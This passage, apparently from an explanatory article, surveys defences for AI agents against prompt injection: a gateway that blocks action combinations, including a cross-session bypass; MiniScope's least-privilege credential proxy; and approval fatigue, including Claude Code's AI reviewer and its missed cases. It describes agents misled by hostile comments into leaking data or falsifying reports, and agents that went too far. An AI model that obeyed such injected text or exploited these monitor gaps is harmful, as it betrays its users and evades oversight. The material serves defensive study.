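| AgentDojo, data theft | 75–100% | 0% | Not tested |
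| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% | Not tested |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% | Not tested |

The gateway did best against data theft, which usually requires two different actions, and worst against direct harm, where a single permitted action does the damage. If a comment misleads the report agent into putting false figures in the report, the agent needs only the right to write the report, so the gateway has no combination of actions to block.

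The last column shows that leaving one pair off the list let almost 40% of the InjecAgent data thefts through. Muruaga's own list for AgentDojo also lacked a pair, "read and delete", which accounted for four of the 18 attacks that succeeded in the 609 AgentDojo cases. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as adding a calendar entry.

The gateway also reduced how many tasks the agent completed. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave those approvals. In the banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. The rate without approvals would apply during Nadia's flight. Speed wasn't a problem, since 99% of the checks took 0.24 milliseconds or less on an idle laptop.

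These results are stronger evidence about the mechanism than about how it would perform in a company. Muruaga wrote the rules for each test and corrected faulty ones before the final runs. The inserted attacks didn't adapt when the gateway refused them. Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants against the system itself, and the gateway blocked 23. The other read data in one session and sent it in another, which works because the gateway's history restarts with each session. A company whose agents keep notes between sessions would need a gateway that keeps its history between sessions too.

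### Keeping the credential away from the agent

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley and IBM, places a program between the agent and the user's accounts. This program holds the real credentials, much as Sweeney's delegation server does, and the agent gets only a token for the current session.

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan.
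3. If the user hasn't already granted them, it asks her to allow them once, for this session or always, or to refuse.
4. It checks each call against the granted permissions, adds the real credential and forwards the call to the service.

The second step is harder than it looks because services often offer several permissions for the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations work with more than one. MiniScope gives each permission v a cost equal to the number of operations it allows. It sets xᵥ to 1 if it selects the permission and 0 if it doesn't, then minimises

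Σ cost(v) · xᵥ

while making sure that at least one selected permission covers every planned call. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether this solution is unique. Two sets of permissions can have the same cost but allow different operations, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

Zhu and colleagues compared this calculation with asking a language model to choose the permissions, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. Commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–7% to the agent's running time. The calculation also showed that six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, only read emails but requested permission to change and delete them.

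MiniScope can stop some prompt injections. If an email misleads an agent with read access into trying to delete messages, the agent needs another permission, and the user gets an unexpected request. But Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within a granted permission. If Nadia has allowed both reading and sending, a misled agent can ask MiniScope to send the figures to a stranger, and MiniScope will attach her real credential to the request. Because the credential is hidden, the agent can't leak it or use it elsewhere, but it can still misuse it through the intermediary.

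The agent also writes the plan, and Zhou and Zhang point out that the smallest set of permissions for a plan can still be more than the task needs. Nadia's agent could draw the charts itself or send the figures to an outside firm. If it proposes only the second plan, MiniScope will calculate the minimum permissions only for that plan.

The main drawback for users is the number of interruptions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user simulated by a language model had to confirm a quarter as often as in a system that asked about each operation separately. No real people took part, and the security analysis assumes that users make the right decisions.

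### Approval fatigue

Users often approve requests without much thought. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For instance, a prompt to approve running a script may not show what the script will do.

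Anthropic has published the largest body of evidence, from its coding agent Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with one for an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

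Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with a language model that reviews each action. This reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is strong evidence that approval gets worse with repetition.

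The automatic reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. Text injected into a spreadsheet therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. However, in an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the reviewer let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

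Delegation makes consent harder to judge. When one Claude Code agent brings in another, the second receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user. A misled report agent could instruct a helper to send the figures to a stranger, and the request would look fully authorized in the helper's session. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while it can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's. It also checks the helper's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

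Better approval prompts could help too. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system in which "always allow" covers only a defined boundary instead of everything a tool can do. Of its 16 participants, 15 preferred it to the ordinary version, and 14 would let a model decide when to ask them, but only for low-stakes tasks. The sample is too small to show how the system would work over months. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links the requested action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. A user who sees only "send email?" might not know that the agent has just read a confidential file.

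People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, although some of the plan rejections may be about the plan's quality. Nadia could review a plan on Thursday evening, before her flight. The agent would write that plan before it read the hostile comment, so her approval would protect her only if something outside the model held the agent to the plan overnight. If Claude Code's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code normally asks the user what to do. When the agent runs unattended, Claude Code ends the process instead, so Nadia would find an unfinished report when she landed.
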